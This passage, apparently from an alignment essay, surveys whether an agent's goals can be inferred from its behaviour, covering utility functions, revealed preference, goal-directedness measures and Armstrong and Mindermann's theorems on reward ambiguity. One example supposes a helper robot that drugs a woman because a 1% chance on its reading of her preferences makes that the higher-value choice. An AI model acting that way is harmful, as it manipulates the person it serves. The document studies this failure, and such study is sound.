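| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share who recover | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

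Both sets of beliefs agree with everything the AI has seen. They differ only about types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure changes on the second drug. The AI gives treatment 1 to patients on that drug if it has beliefs A, and treatment 0 if it has beliefs B.

Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients, and the second drug doesn't change their blood pressure, so their results are known. Treatment 1 works for both types and treatment 0 for only one, which puts treatment 1 ahead by 0.2. Either treatment could be the better one for all of the other 60%, which could move the difference by up to 0.6 in either direction. As far as the AI can tell, the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 is therefore somewhere between $-0.4$ and 0.8.

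Bellot and colleagues express this as two lower bounds, $-0.4$ for the advantage of treatment 1 and $-0.8$ for the advantage of treatment 0. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other one's lower bound is above zero, so here she can't rule out either. They call an agent *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all but one. With only two treatments, the two definitions are equivalent. If more than two-thirds of patients had started at level 1 and had responded in the same way, treatment 1's advantage would have been positive whatever the AI believed about the rest.

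Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds narrow if the agent has also learned in environments where somebody has fixed some of the variables that the new situation will fix. If the second drug also changed patients' weight, for instance, a trial that controlled only weight could still help. If the AI had already learned from patients taking the second drug itself, the bounds would close completely. But if the AI knows that something about blood pressure will change and neither it nor the observer knows how, the bounds fall to $-1$, and the data rule out nothing. The bound for treatment 0 also falls to $-1$, though the bound for treatment 1 does not, if the AI moves to older patients and the observer knows only that 90% of them will be at level 1.

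An observer with the complete policy can predict what the AI will do without these bounds, by looking up the entry for its first patient on the second drug. If the AI picks treatment 0, she can infer that it believes treatment 0 works better for these patients, provided that it wants them to recover.

Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that may have formed its own idea of health during training. If the observer knows only that the AI counts at least 90% of the recovered patients at level 1 as healthy, the bounds widen from $-0.4$ and $-0.8$ to $-0.64$ and $-0.82$. If she doesn't know how this idea of health relates to recovery, both fall to $-1$, even though she still assumes that the AI understands its training environment perfectly.

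## Does every agent have a utility function to be found?

The methods so far assume that the agent maximises something, and some of them, such as Amin and Singh's, return an answer even when it doesn't. An observer who has the complete policy might want to check this assumption first. Whether she can depends on which inputs she allows the utility function to have.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

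Suppose a robot twitches its arm once a second, whatever happens around it. It doesn't seem to want anything. But Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that if utility can depend on the whole history, including the agent's own actions, then every policy maximises some utility function. For a robot with policy $\pi$, one such function is

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ takes at that point,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

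The robot always produces a history worth 1 in every environment, so no other policy can do better. The same construction works for a mouse that runs away from cheese, and for a rock, whose policy is to do nothing. If an agent acts at random, we can assign utility 1 to every history that contains only actions it sometimes takes. Its policy is then optimal, but so is any other policy that takes only those actions.

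This function is useless for prediction, because the observer needs the whole policy to write it down. It also doesn't describe a desire to twitch in any ordinary sense. A robot that wanted to keep twitching might guard its power cable, but this one lets anyone unplug it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions don't exclude such functions. An agent's choices can violate the conditions only if the same outcome appears in more than one choice, and a whole history never does, because it includes the choice itself. The usual argument for transitive preferences fails for the same reason. An agent that prefers cheese to nuts, nuts to seeds and seeds to cheese will pay for a series of trades that returns it to where it started, only poorer, and Levine suggests that competition may eliminate such agents. But a mouse in an exercise wheel also spends energy to end up where it started, and it isn't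 being exploited. If an agent may value the trading itself, no series of trades can prove that its preferences are circular.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts Shah's conclusion that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that such arguments still give a reason to expect agents to become more goal-directed. She may be right, but her claim is about how agents develop, so the observer can't tell from it whether the robot in front of her has developed that way.

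### Restricting what utility can depend on

The claim that an agent maximises utility is more informative when the observer limits what the utility can depend on. If utility depends only on the objects in the room, and the robot's twitching never moves any of them, the only explanation that fits its behaviour is that it cannot influence anything it might care about.

The observer can also require the same utility function to fit in every environment. A thermostat in an ordinary house behaves as if it wanted the room to be at 20 degrees. Levine imagines connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Each drop in temperature switches on more cooling, so the room keeps getting colder. Wanting 20 degrees no longer explains what the thermostat does, unless the observer adds that it falsely believes it is still connected to a heater.

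For shoppers, economists know exactly what such a restriction excludes. Suppose a woman buys bread and cheese in two different weeks:

| Week | Price of a loaf | Price of a cheese | What she buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1 | €2 | 1 loaf, 2 cheeses | €5 | €4 |
| 2 | €2 | €1 | 2 loaves, 1 cheese | €5 | €4 |

In week 1 she could have bought the other basket and spent the remaining €1 on more food. If more food is always better for her, she must strictly prefer the basket with two cheeses. By the same reasoning, her purchase in week 2 implies that she strictly prefers the basket with two loaves. No utility function that depends only on the basket and always increases with more food can fit both purchases.

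The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* rules out contradictions like this one, including longer circles of purchases. Call one basket revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more. If a chain of such comparisons leads from basket $x_i$ to basket $x_j$, then $x_i$ must not have been strictly cheaper than $x_j$ when she bought $x_j$. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases fits some increasing utility function if and only if it contains no such contradiction. Equivalently, there must be a number $u_i$ and a positive number $\lambda_i$ for each purchase such that

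$$u_j \;\leq\; u_i + \lambda_i\, p_i \cdot (x_j - x_i) \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j,$$

where $p_i$ is the list of prices at purchase $i$. Here $u_i$ is the utility of the basket, and $\lambda_i$ is roughly what an extra euro was worth to the shopper at the time. In the example, the other basket was €1 cheaper each week, so the inequalities are $u_2 \leq u_1 - \lambda_1$ and $u_1 \leq u_2 - \lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0 \leq -\lambda_1 - \lambda_2$, which is impossible. When the numbers do exist, the observer can build a utility function from them by giving each basket $x$ the smallest of the values $u_i + \lambda_i\, p_i \cdot (x - x_i)$.

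The test depends on both restrictions. Without the rule that more is better, any set of purchases is consistent with a shopper who doesn't care what she eats. Any set of purchases can also be explained if utility can depend on prices, perhaps because she enjoys buying expensive things. Even with both restrictions, many utility functions fit the purchases of a shopper who passes the test, because a finite number of purchases can't single one out.

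Reinforcement learning usually assumes that reward depends only on the current state and action. David Abel and colleagues showed in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks can't be expressed with such a reward. Suppose a mouse moves back and forth between two rooms, each with a left door and a right door. It is happy to use the left door in one room and the right door in the other, but it dislikes using the same side in both. If a reward makes both of the acceptable routines optimal, then left and right must both be best actions in each room. Always going left would then be optimal too, even though the mouse dislikes it.

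A utility function over histories can express this task, and so can a reward if the state records which door the mouse used last. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward for a task or reports that none exists. Any fixed policy is optimal for some reward, such as one that gives 1 for the action the policy picks in each room and 0 for anything else. The difficulty arises only when a reward has to accept several policies and reject mixtures of them.

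### When people break the axioms

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described pairs of choices in which reasonable people seem to violate expected utility theory. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a version with smaller sums in 1979:

| Question | Safer option | Riskier option | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 for certain | 2,500 with probability 33%, 2,400 with 66%, nothing with 1% | Safer (82%) |
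| 2 | 2,400 with probability 34%, otherwise nothing | 2,500 with probability 33%, otherwise nothing | Riskier (83%) |

If we set the utility of nothing to 0, choosing the safer option in the first question means that $u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.66\,u(2400)$, or

$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500).$$

Choosing the riskier option in the second question implies the opposite. An observer who asked only the first question would conclude that 2,400 has more than 97% of the utility of 2,500, but if she asked only the second, she would conclude that it has less. Either answer alone is easy to fit with a utility function, so she discovers the contradiction only if she asks both questions.

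Wording alone can have a similar effect. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the safe programme as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When they described it as one under which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it.

One reading is that people have a fixed utility function and make mistakes in pursuing it. The statistician Leonard Savage first made the choices that Allais expected, but he changed one choice after laying out the lotteries differently, and wrote that he had corrected an error. This reading is attractive for the disease question, since few people would insist that 200 survivors out of 600 are better than 400 deaths.

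In the Allais problem, however, a person might stand by both choices. Suppose money is worth its face value to her, but getting nothing after turning down a certain 2,400 would cause her regret as bad as losing another 1,000. The riskier option in the first question is then worth $825 + 1584 - 10 = 2399$, just below the safe 2,400. In the second question she has no certain sum to turn down, so regret doesn't arise, and the riskier option is worth 825 against 816. She therefore has a utility function, provided that "nothing" and "nothing, with regret" count as different outcomes. But if the observer accepts every such distinction, including the wording of a question, then any behaviour fits some utility function, as with the twitching robot.

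The other reading is that people have no fixed utility function. *is strong coherence anti natural* argues that humans and other animals instead have values whose influence on their decisions varies with context. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a simpler case, a robot programmed to shoot a laser at anything that appears blue. Its makers may have had a goal, but the robot only follows a rule, and the essay argues that it isn't minimising anything.

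The same uncertainty arises with a language model. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model, navigate small grids to a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door to unlock. In those grids, the model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues treat the key as a distraction. One could also say that the model places a small value on keys, or that it collects them out of habit without valuing them. The complete policy would show how often the model goes for a key in every possible grid, but by itself it wouldn't show which description is right, so dividing behaviour into goals and errors is a separate problem.

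Afriat's approach at least lets the observer measure the inconsistency. The observer shrinks the shopper's budget in each comparison until the contradiction disappears. This happens at 80% of the original €5, because the other basket then costs exactly the whole €4 budget and no longer counts as strictly cheaper. The 80% can be read as a sign that the shopper has a fixed utility function and may be wasting up to a fifth of her money, or as a measure of how close she comes to having such a function.

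### Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

A more general approach is to test whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a description without one. Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg proposed such a test in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They compare the hypothesis that a system is a device, which turns inputs into outputs by some rule, with the hypothesis that it is an agent, which pursues a utility function apart from an occasional random action. Each extra bit in a description's length halves its prior weight. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent.

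Comparing description lengths gives an observer a reason to reject the trivial utility function. To describe the twitching robot as an agent, the observer has to write out its rule and then add that the robot wants to follow it. If the addition takes ten bits, the device description starts out 1,024 times as likely and stays so, because both descriptions make the same predictions. Ronny Fernandez makes a similar objection to Shah in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. For a mouse that finds the cheese in a thousand different mazes, the agent description can be shorter, because a list of the mouse's turns grows with every maze while "it takes the shortest way to the cheese" stays the same length. The test is still partly arbitrary, because the length of a description depends on the language the observer uses.

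MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score behaviour by how much better a given goal predicts it than chance does. For an agent with $k$ actions in each state, their *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_u(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{k}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that the close variant of the Boltzmann rule gives for an agent that pursues $u$ with reliability $\beta$ and is otherwise as random as possible. The formula uses the $\beta$ that fits best, so an agent doesn't have to be perfect to score well. If the observer doesn't know $u$, she takes the highest score over all the utility functions she considers.

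Suppose cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's move is

$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 \approx -0.50.$$

A coin toss gives $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. Even with a score of 0.19, the evidence accumulates with each choice. Over a typical run of 100 choices, the model with a goal makes the mouse's behaviour more than 200 million times as probable as coin-tossing does.

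The score depends heavily on what the observer lets utility depend on. Applying the formula to five mice gives:

| What the mouse does | Utility depends on getting the cheese | Utility depends on ending up on the left | Utility depends on the move and the cheese's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
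| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as the one that always finds it, because $\beta$ can be negative. Both behave too consistently for it to be an accident. In the last column, every mouse with a fixed rule gets the maximum score. This is another case of the trivial utility function. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would reveal little. They avoid the problem by leaving the agent's actions out of the utility function, whereas Orseau and colleagues penalise complicated utility functions.

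A high score doesn't show that the observer has found the agent's goal. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues had an agent cross a windy grid to reach a goal region, which they enlarged from one square to four. The agent followed the best policy each time, but its score for the true reward fell because more policies did well when the goal was easier to reach. When they searched for the utility function with the highest score, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

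The score also covers only the situations the agent reaches. Two nearly identical policies can have very different scores if they differ in the first move and so spend their time in different parts of the grid. An observer who can try every environment can see such differences, but she still has to decide how much weight to give each environment.

### The intentional stance

MacDermott and colleagues base their measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*. We take this stance towards something when we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett holds that we are justified in saying it has those beliefs and desires when such predictions work. He considers a lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is and believes it is already in the best place. This description fits perfectly, but we could predict just as well without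 it that the lectern won't move. The same reply applies to the rock and the twitching robot.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their cases are less troubling than they look. For example, they say that wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese in a maze that has none, because every policy is equally good at finding it. This is true in that maze, and MEG sensibly gives every policy a score of zero there, since the maze provides no evidence either way. The observer can instead build a maze with cheese in it.

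They also ask how to tell whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An observer with unlimited experiments can answer much of this by swapping the cheese for another food or feeding the mouse beforehand. But she has to think of the distinction first, and no list of possible distinctions is complete. MacDermott and colleagues concede that a score can be misleadingly low if the agent cares about something that nobody thought to measure.

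Their example of two mice competing for the same cheese raises a different problem. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, its best move depends on whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculation is intractable because each mouse has to reason about the other's reasoning. This is a problem for practical measurement, but less of one for an observer with unlimited computing power. She could fix one mouse's policy and treat it as part of the other's environment, but she would also need to know what each mouse believes about its rival.

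Rajcic and Søgaard see a conflict between Dennett's view and the idea of measurement. The intentional stance allows several descriptions of the same system, each valid where it predicts well. They argue that, on this view, a score shows only how a system relates to the framework someone has chosen to model it. They are right that every score depends on such choices, since the mouse that always goes left scores 0 or 0.69 depending on the column. But once the observer has chosen a column, she can't also choose the score, and the coin-tossing mouse scores zero in all three. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures where the assumptions are explicit and suit the setting.

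Dennett's view needs some adjustment for an observer who has the complete policy. She can already predict everything the agent will do, so attributing a goal can't improve her predictions. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict human behaviour from physics alone, and he argued that they would still miss something real if they never saw people as having beliefs and desires. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he explained that a pattern is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every detail. By this standard, "it takes the shortest way to the cheese" describes a real pattern in a mouse's behaviour if it can replace an enormous table of the mouse's actions with only a few exceptions.

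This also makes having a utility function a matter of degree. Shea observes in *Representation and Agency* that pursuing several goals requires trading them off in a fairly stable way. His example is holding back at a buffet because his friends would think less of him. If he weighed food against their opinion differently from one minute to the next, he would undo his own efforts, and a utility function would describe his behaviour poorly. Someone who makes the Allais choices but is otherwise consistent comes much closer to having a utility function.

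A drawback of Dennett's view is that there may be no fact about which of two equally good descriptions is correct. The settler, who enjoys living in room B, and the arriver, who enjoys moving there, behave identically in every maze at a given discount factor. If neither reward function is simpler or predicts better, Dennett has no reason to say that the mouse has one rather than the other.

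## What if the observer does not know how the agent plans?

The settler and the arriver want different things, but both plan perfectly. If the observer doesn't know how well an agent plans, many more goals fit its behaviour, including the exact opposite of what it wants.

### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano's 2015 "easy goal inference problem" isolates this difficulty by giving the observer a person's complete policy and unlimited computing power. The observer must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers the problem wide open and thinks it would stay very hard even for a person making simple decisions in a toy universe.

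A machine that only predicts a person can only imitate her. Suppose a chess player wants to win, regularly overlooks long diagonal moves, and never cheats. Both habits make her lose games, and both are regularities in her policy. A machine that plays on her behalf should drop the first habit and keep the second, so it needs a model of her mistakes that specifies which parts of her policy to discard. Christiano concludes that this error model is the main part of the problem, not a detail to add later.

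Researchers can't improve a model of an agent's mistakes just by checking its predictions, which is how they usually improve models. Suppose a player never cheats. She may want to win fairly, or she may want to win by any means but never think of cheating. Both explanations predict the same moves, so an observer who picks the model that predicts best has no reason to prefer either.

Common error models, such as noisy observations or the Boltzmann rule, are simple. Christiano objects that people are not rational agents with some noise on top, because their decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If there is a principled answer to what the brain optimises, he thinks it is probably something like reproductive success, which is not the answer people are looking for. He expects that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed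 goals would be about as hard as describing all of their behaviour. Cognitive science may even show that the question of what the brain optimises is not well defined.

He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are close to rational. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company.

### Every goal fits every policy

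Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a theorem about this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their observer knows the environment and the agent's policy $\pi$. She looks for a *decomposition*, a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ that together produce the policy, so $p(R) = \pi$. Rewards lie between $-1$ and $1$ and can depend on the state and the action. The state can include the whole history, so the theorem also covers complete policies.

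The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into $\pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. So a mouse that always runs to the cheese may want only to sit under the lamp, if its planner sends it to the cheese whatever it wants.

That planner looks like a cheat, because it ignores its reward. But we can get the same result with a planner that responds to its reward as fully as a perfect one does. Define the negative of a planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

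$$(-p)(-R) = p(R),$$

so negating both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged. If $p$ is the optimal planner, then $-p$ always looks for the *lowest* value it can achieve.

Suppose two mice each choose a room to stay in forever, with a discount factor of 0.9. The ordinary mouse likes cheese and maximises its reward, while the perverse mouse hates cheese and minimises its reward.

| Room | Reward per step, ordinary mouse | Value of staying, ordinary mouse | Reward per step, perverse mouse | Value of staying, perverse mouse |
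|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 1 | 10 | −1 | −10 |
| Water | 0.3 | 3 | −0.3 | −3 |
| Lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choice | | Cheese (highest) | | Cheese (lowest) |

Building more mazes doesn't help the observer tell the ordinary mouse from the perverse one. In any maze, whatever its dynamics, a plan's value to the perverse mouse is the negative of its value to the ordinary mouse, so the ordinary mouse's best plan is the perverse mouse's worst, and both follow it. Amin and Singh's search would assign the water room a reward of 0.3 for both mice, on a scale where the lamp room is 0 and the cheese room is 1. This is right for the ordinary mouse, but on the same scale the perverse mouse values the lamp room at 1, water at 0.7 and cheese at 0. A Boltzmann-rational mouse also has a perverse double, which usually picks what is worst for it and occasionally picks something better.

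To Amin and Singh's two kinds of ambiguity, one harmless and one that more environments remove, Armstrong and Mindermann add a third, which no number of environments need remove and which can reverse what a helper ought to do. They connect it to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise. It also shows up in the probabilities. To judge how well a reward explains a policy, the observer needs

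$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

and this is undefined until she decides how probable each planner is.

Natural selection does not rule out the perverse mouse, though nobody believes it exists. Selection favours mice that eat, whether or not they enjoy eating, and the perverse mouse eats exactly as much as the ordinary one.

### How much a helper can lose

Suppose a robot acts on the mouse's behalf without knowing its reward function. The robot's *regret* is the value it loses by following policy $\pi$ instead of the best policy for the true reward:

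$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^\pi_R.$$

Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that an agent with an arbitrarily corrupted reward signal can't guarantee a regret below half the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a helper who knows nothing about the planner is in the same position. For every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac12 \max_{\pi',\,R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

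This follows because the negative of every possible reward function is also possible. Let $M$ be the largest possible regret, and suppose the policy $\pi'$ has this regret for the reward $R$. The robot's policy either has a regret of at least $M/2$ for $R$ or does better than $\pi'$ under $R$ by more than $M/2$. In the second case, it does worse than $\pi'$ by the same amount under $-R$, so its regret for $-R$ is more than $M/2$.

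For example, the robot may have to carry the mouse to the cheese room or the lamp room, where the mouse will stay forever. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of 1 and $-1$, a wrong choice gives a regret of 20. If the robot tosses a coin, its expected regret is 10 whichever room the mouse prefers, and no other rule guarantees a lower expected regret.

The bound is for the worst case, and it would be the same if the robot had never seen the mouse. A robot that considers the perverse mouse very unlikely can expect to do much better by choosing the cheese room, but its confidence then comes from an assumption about how mice plan.

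A complete policy also contains entries for what a person would do after somebody has manipulated or drugged her. An observer could decide that the drug overrides what she wants, or that she is still rational and now wants whatever she pursues. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a helper may exploit the second reading even if it considers that reading very unlikely. Suppose the woman's own choices are worth 5 to her. With a drug, the robot could make her pursue something so easy to get that it would be worth 10 on the second reading and 4.96 on the first. If the robot gives the second reading a probability of 1%, drugging her has an expected value of

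$$0.01 \times 10 + 0.99 \times 4.96 \approx 5.01,$$

so the robot drugs her.

### Adding a preference for simple explanations

Results like these are called *no free lunch theorems*. They usually show that no method can beat all the others if every possibility counts equally. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which treats simpler possibilities as more probable. To make this precise, researchers measure an object's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity* $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. As in *Agents and Devices*, each extra bit of complexity halves the prior probability.

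Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that this remedy doesn't remove the problem. They start with three decompositions that they call degenerate:

| Decomposition | Planner | Reward | What it amounts to for the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule |
| $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action $\pi$ takes, otherwise 0 | It wants only to do what it does |
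| $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action $\pi$ takes, otherwise 0 | It hates what it does, and does what it hates most |

All three fit the policy perfectly, and all three have short descriptions. Any decomposition $(p,R)$ of the policy gives us a program for $\pi$, because we can run the planner on the reward. So $\pi$ can't be much more complex than the simplest decomposition. We can also turn a program for $\pi$ into any of the degenerate decompositions by adding a few lines, such as "return 1 if this is the action the policy takes, otherwise 0". With small constants $a$ and $b$ for the extra code,

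$$K(\text{degenerate}) \;\leq\; K(\pi) + a \;\leq\; K(p, R) + a + b.$$

This holds for every decomposition that fits, so none can be more than $a + b$ bits shorter than the degenerate ones. If the shortest program for a person's policy were a billion bits long, the extra code might take a hundred bits.

Negating both a planner and its reward adds just as little to the length of their description. For the optimal planner it may add nothing, because "find the highest value" is as long as "find the lowest value", and "cheese is good" is as long as "cheese is bad".

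Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language *$c$-reasonable* if these four conversions never add more than $c$ bits. In such a language, the degenerate decompositions are within $c$ bits of the shortest one, and the negated version of any decomposition is within $c$ bits of the original. Both results follow almost immediately from the definition, so their importance depends on whether ordinary languages meet it with a small $c$. Ordinary languages seem to, since the conversions take only a line or two of code.

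### The step without a proof

These results don't show that simplicity leads to the wrong answer. The true decomposition could still be the shortest, with the degenerate ones slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann believe the true one is much longer than the degenerate ones, but they call this a conjecture and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
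| Every reward fits every policy under some planner | Theorem |
| A helper can't guarantee less than half the largest possible regret | Theorem |
| The degenerate decompositions are within $c$ bits of the shortest | Theorem for $c$-reasonable languages |
| Negating planner and reward adds at most $c$ bits | Theorem for $c$-reasonable languages |
| Ordinary programming languages have a small $c$ | Argument from examples |
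| A reasonable decomposition of human behaviour is much longer than the shortest | Conjecture |

A reasonable decomposition here is one that agrees with human judgements about what is rational. It has to describe biases in great detail. In one experiment, people thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, and those digits then influenced how much they would pay for goods. The planner has to get the size of this *anchoring* effect right for each person and each product, and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. From a reasonable decomposition we could compute how much a person loses through her biases in every situation. With the degenerate decompositions this calculation is trivial, because the loss is always zero for two of them and always 1 per step for the third.

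Even an observer who knew the agent's complete policy would have to choose how to interpret it. Americans and Indians give systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about which answers to the Allais questions are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Asking the agent about her own values doesn't tell us which interpretation is right, because people's answers depend on when and how we ask, and can shift with the order of the questions.

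Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate wants from errors. The closest thing is economists' assumption that people want what they choose, but a person who fails to do something she could have done didn't necessarily want to fail.

Such choices are hard to avoid. Suppose a mouse takes the shortest way to the cheese, except that it always turns left in a lit corridor. We can say that the mouse wants cheese but its planner has a left-turning bias, or that it wants cheese and also likes turning left in the light. The rule is about equally long whether we put it in the planner or in the reward, so we can't tell which is right by choosing the shorter description. When the cheese is on the right, a robot that treats the left turn as a bias will steer the mouse right, while one that treats it as a preference will let the mouse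 turn left.

### Goals about the physical world

The trivial utility function for the twitching robot stopped working once utility could depend only on the objects in the room. We can try the same restriction here by requiring the reward to depend only on the physical state of the maze, not on the agent's actions or memories, and to be the same function in every environment.

This eliminates the mouse that wants only to do what it does. Its reward function gives different numbers to two actions in the same room, which a function of the room can't do. The function would also have to change from maze to maze, because the mouse turns left in a given room of one maze and right in the same room of another. The mouse that does what it hates most drops out for the same reasons. Other decompositions remain:

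| Decomposition | Reward a function of the physical state? | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Wants nothing, follows a fixed rule | Yes, zero everywhere | Yes |
| Wants only to do what it does | No | No |
| Hates what it does, does what it hates most | No | No |
| True planner and true reward, both negated | Yes, if the true reward is | Yes |
| Wants to sit under the lamp, follows a fixed rule | Yes | Yes |

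The last row can hold any goal, because a fixed-rule planner already produces all of the behaviour. Adding a goal lengthens the description only by the few bits needed to name it. For example, a person's complete policy fits the goal of making the sea saltier, and the description is hardly longer than that of her policy alone. Restricting the reward eliminates decompositions in which the reward accounts for all of the behaviour, but not those in which the planner does.

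The observer could also require the planner to respond to its reward. This rules out a planner that always follows a fixed rule, but not one that follows the rule for all rewards except one, which takes only a little more code. It also doesn't rule out the negated planner, which responds to rewards exactly as much as the original does.

Even decompositions that have been ruled out can become possible again if the observer defines the physical state differently. The mouse's muscles and brain are physical, as is the layout of the maze. If the state includes all of them, a reward function can depend on whether the mouse's last movement was the one its policy prescribes. A planner that looks only one step ahead will then reproduce the policy. Leaving the agent's body and memory out of the state prevents this, but it also excludes goals that people have, such as wanting to have kept a promise.

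### Could the true decomposition be the shortest?

The conjecture has met serious objections. It depends on whether the true decomposition is longer than the shortest program for human behaviour. The complexity of human values and biases doesn't settle this, because human behaviour is complicated too. The shortest program might be the true planner running on the true reward. The fixed-rule mouse would then be a slightly longer program that ignores the reward it is given and runs the true planner on the true reward. This is compatible with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove about degenerate decompositions.

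The argument that a reasonable decomposition contains more information than the policy also needs more support. Many programs output the same policy, so specifying one gives more information than the policy does. Yet the shortest of these programs is, by definition, no longer than the complexity of the policy.

A standard identity from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity makes clear what the dispute is about. Because the policy follows from the decomposition,

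$$K(p, R) \approx K(\pi) + K(p, R \mid \pi^*),$$

up to a constant. Here $\pi^*$ is the shortest program for the policy, and the last term is the length of the extra instructions needed to turn that program into the decomposition. If $\pi^*$ already consists of a planner and a reward, those instructions only have to say where to cut. If it is organised in some other way, they may have to go through thousands of habits and say which are errors. The conjecture amounts to the claim that the last term is large.

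Nobody has found short instructions of this kind, which is some evidence for the conjecture. This evidence seems weak, though, because nobody has had the shortest program for a person's behaviour to start from.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) takes people's ability to infer someone's values from a few known ones as evidence that human values are not irreducibly complex. For example, we can predict how a near-stranger feels about scorpions without having seen him meet one. The paper explains this by arguing that values have a rational structure, in which some follow from others, and it cites many studies that explain motivation as the brain computing expected value in a common currency. If that is right, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may well contain something like a planner and a reward, which makes the conjecture less plausible. But a shorter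 description of the true reward also shortens the description of the policy, and so of every degenerate decomposition. The structure of human values therefore can't make the true decomposition much simpler than the degenerate ones.

The simplicity prior might single out the true decomposition even if it is only slightly shorter than its rivals. A decomposition that is 50 bits shorter than another is about $10^{15}$ times as probable under this prior, so two decompositions within $c$ bits of each other can still differ enormously in probability. But the negated decomposition may be exactly as long as the true one, in which case the prior favours neither.

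Simplicity sometimes seems to guide our judgements about people. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, gives only in public, and picks charities that achieve nothing. We could explain each of these facts by a separate bias, but it is simpler to say that he wants to look generous, and many people would accept that as the truth about him. Simplicity is less clearly a guide for anchoring or the Allais choices, where people disagree about what counts as an error. The shortest program can match at most one side's view, and the other side would have no obvious reason to change its mind.

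### The comparison with physics

If Armstrong and Mindermann's argument works, it seems to work against physics too. Physicists explain everything that happens by laws and initial conditions. We could instead have a single law that lists every event in history and no initial conditions, or put the whole list into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Both explanations are about as short as the shortest description of history. Yet few people conclude that simplicity doesn't help us find the laws of nature.

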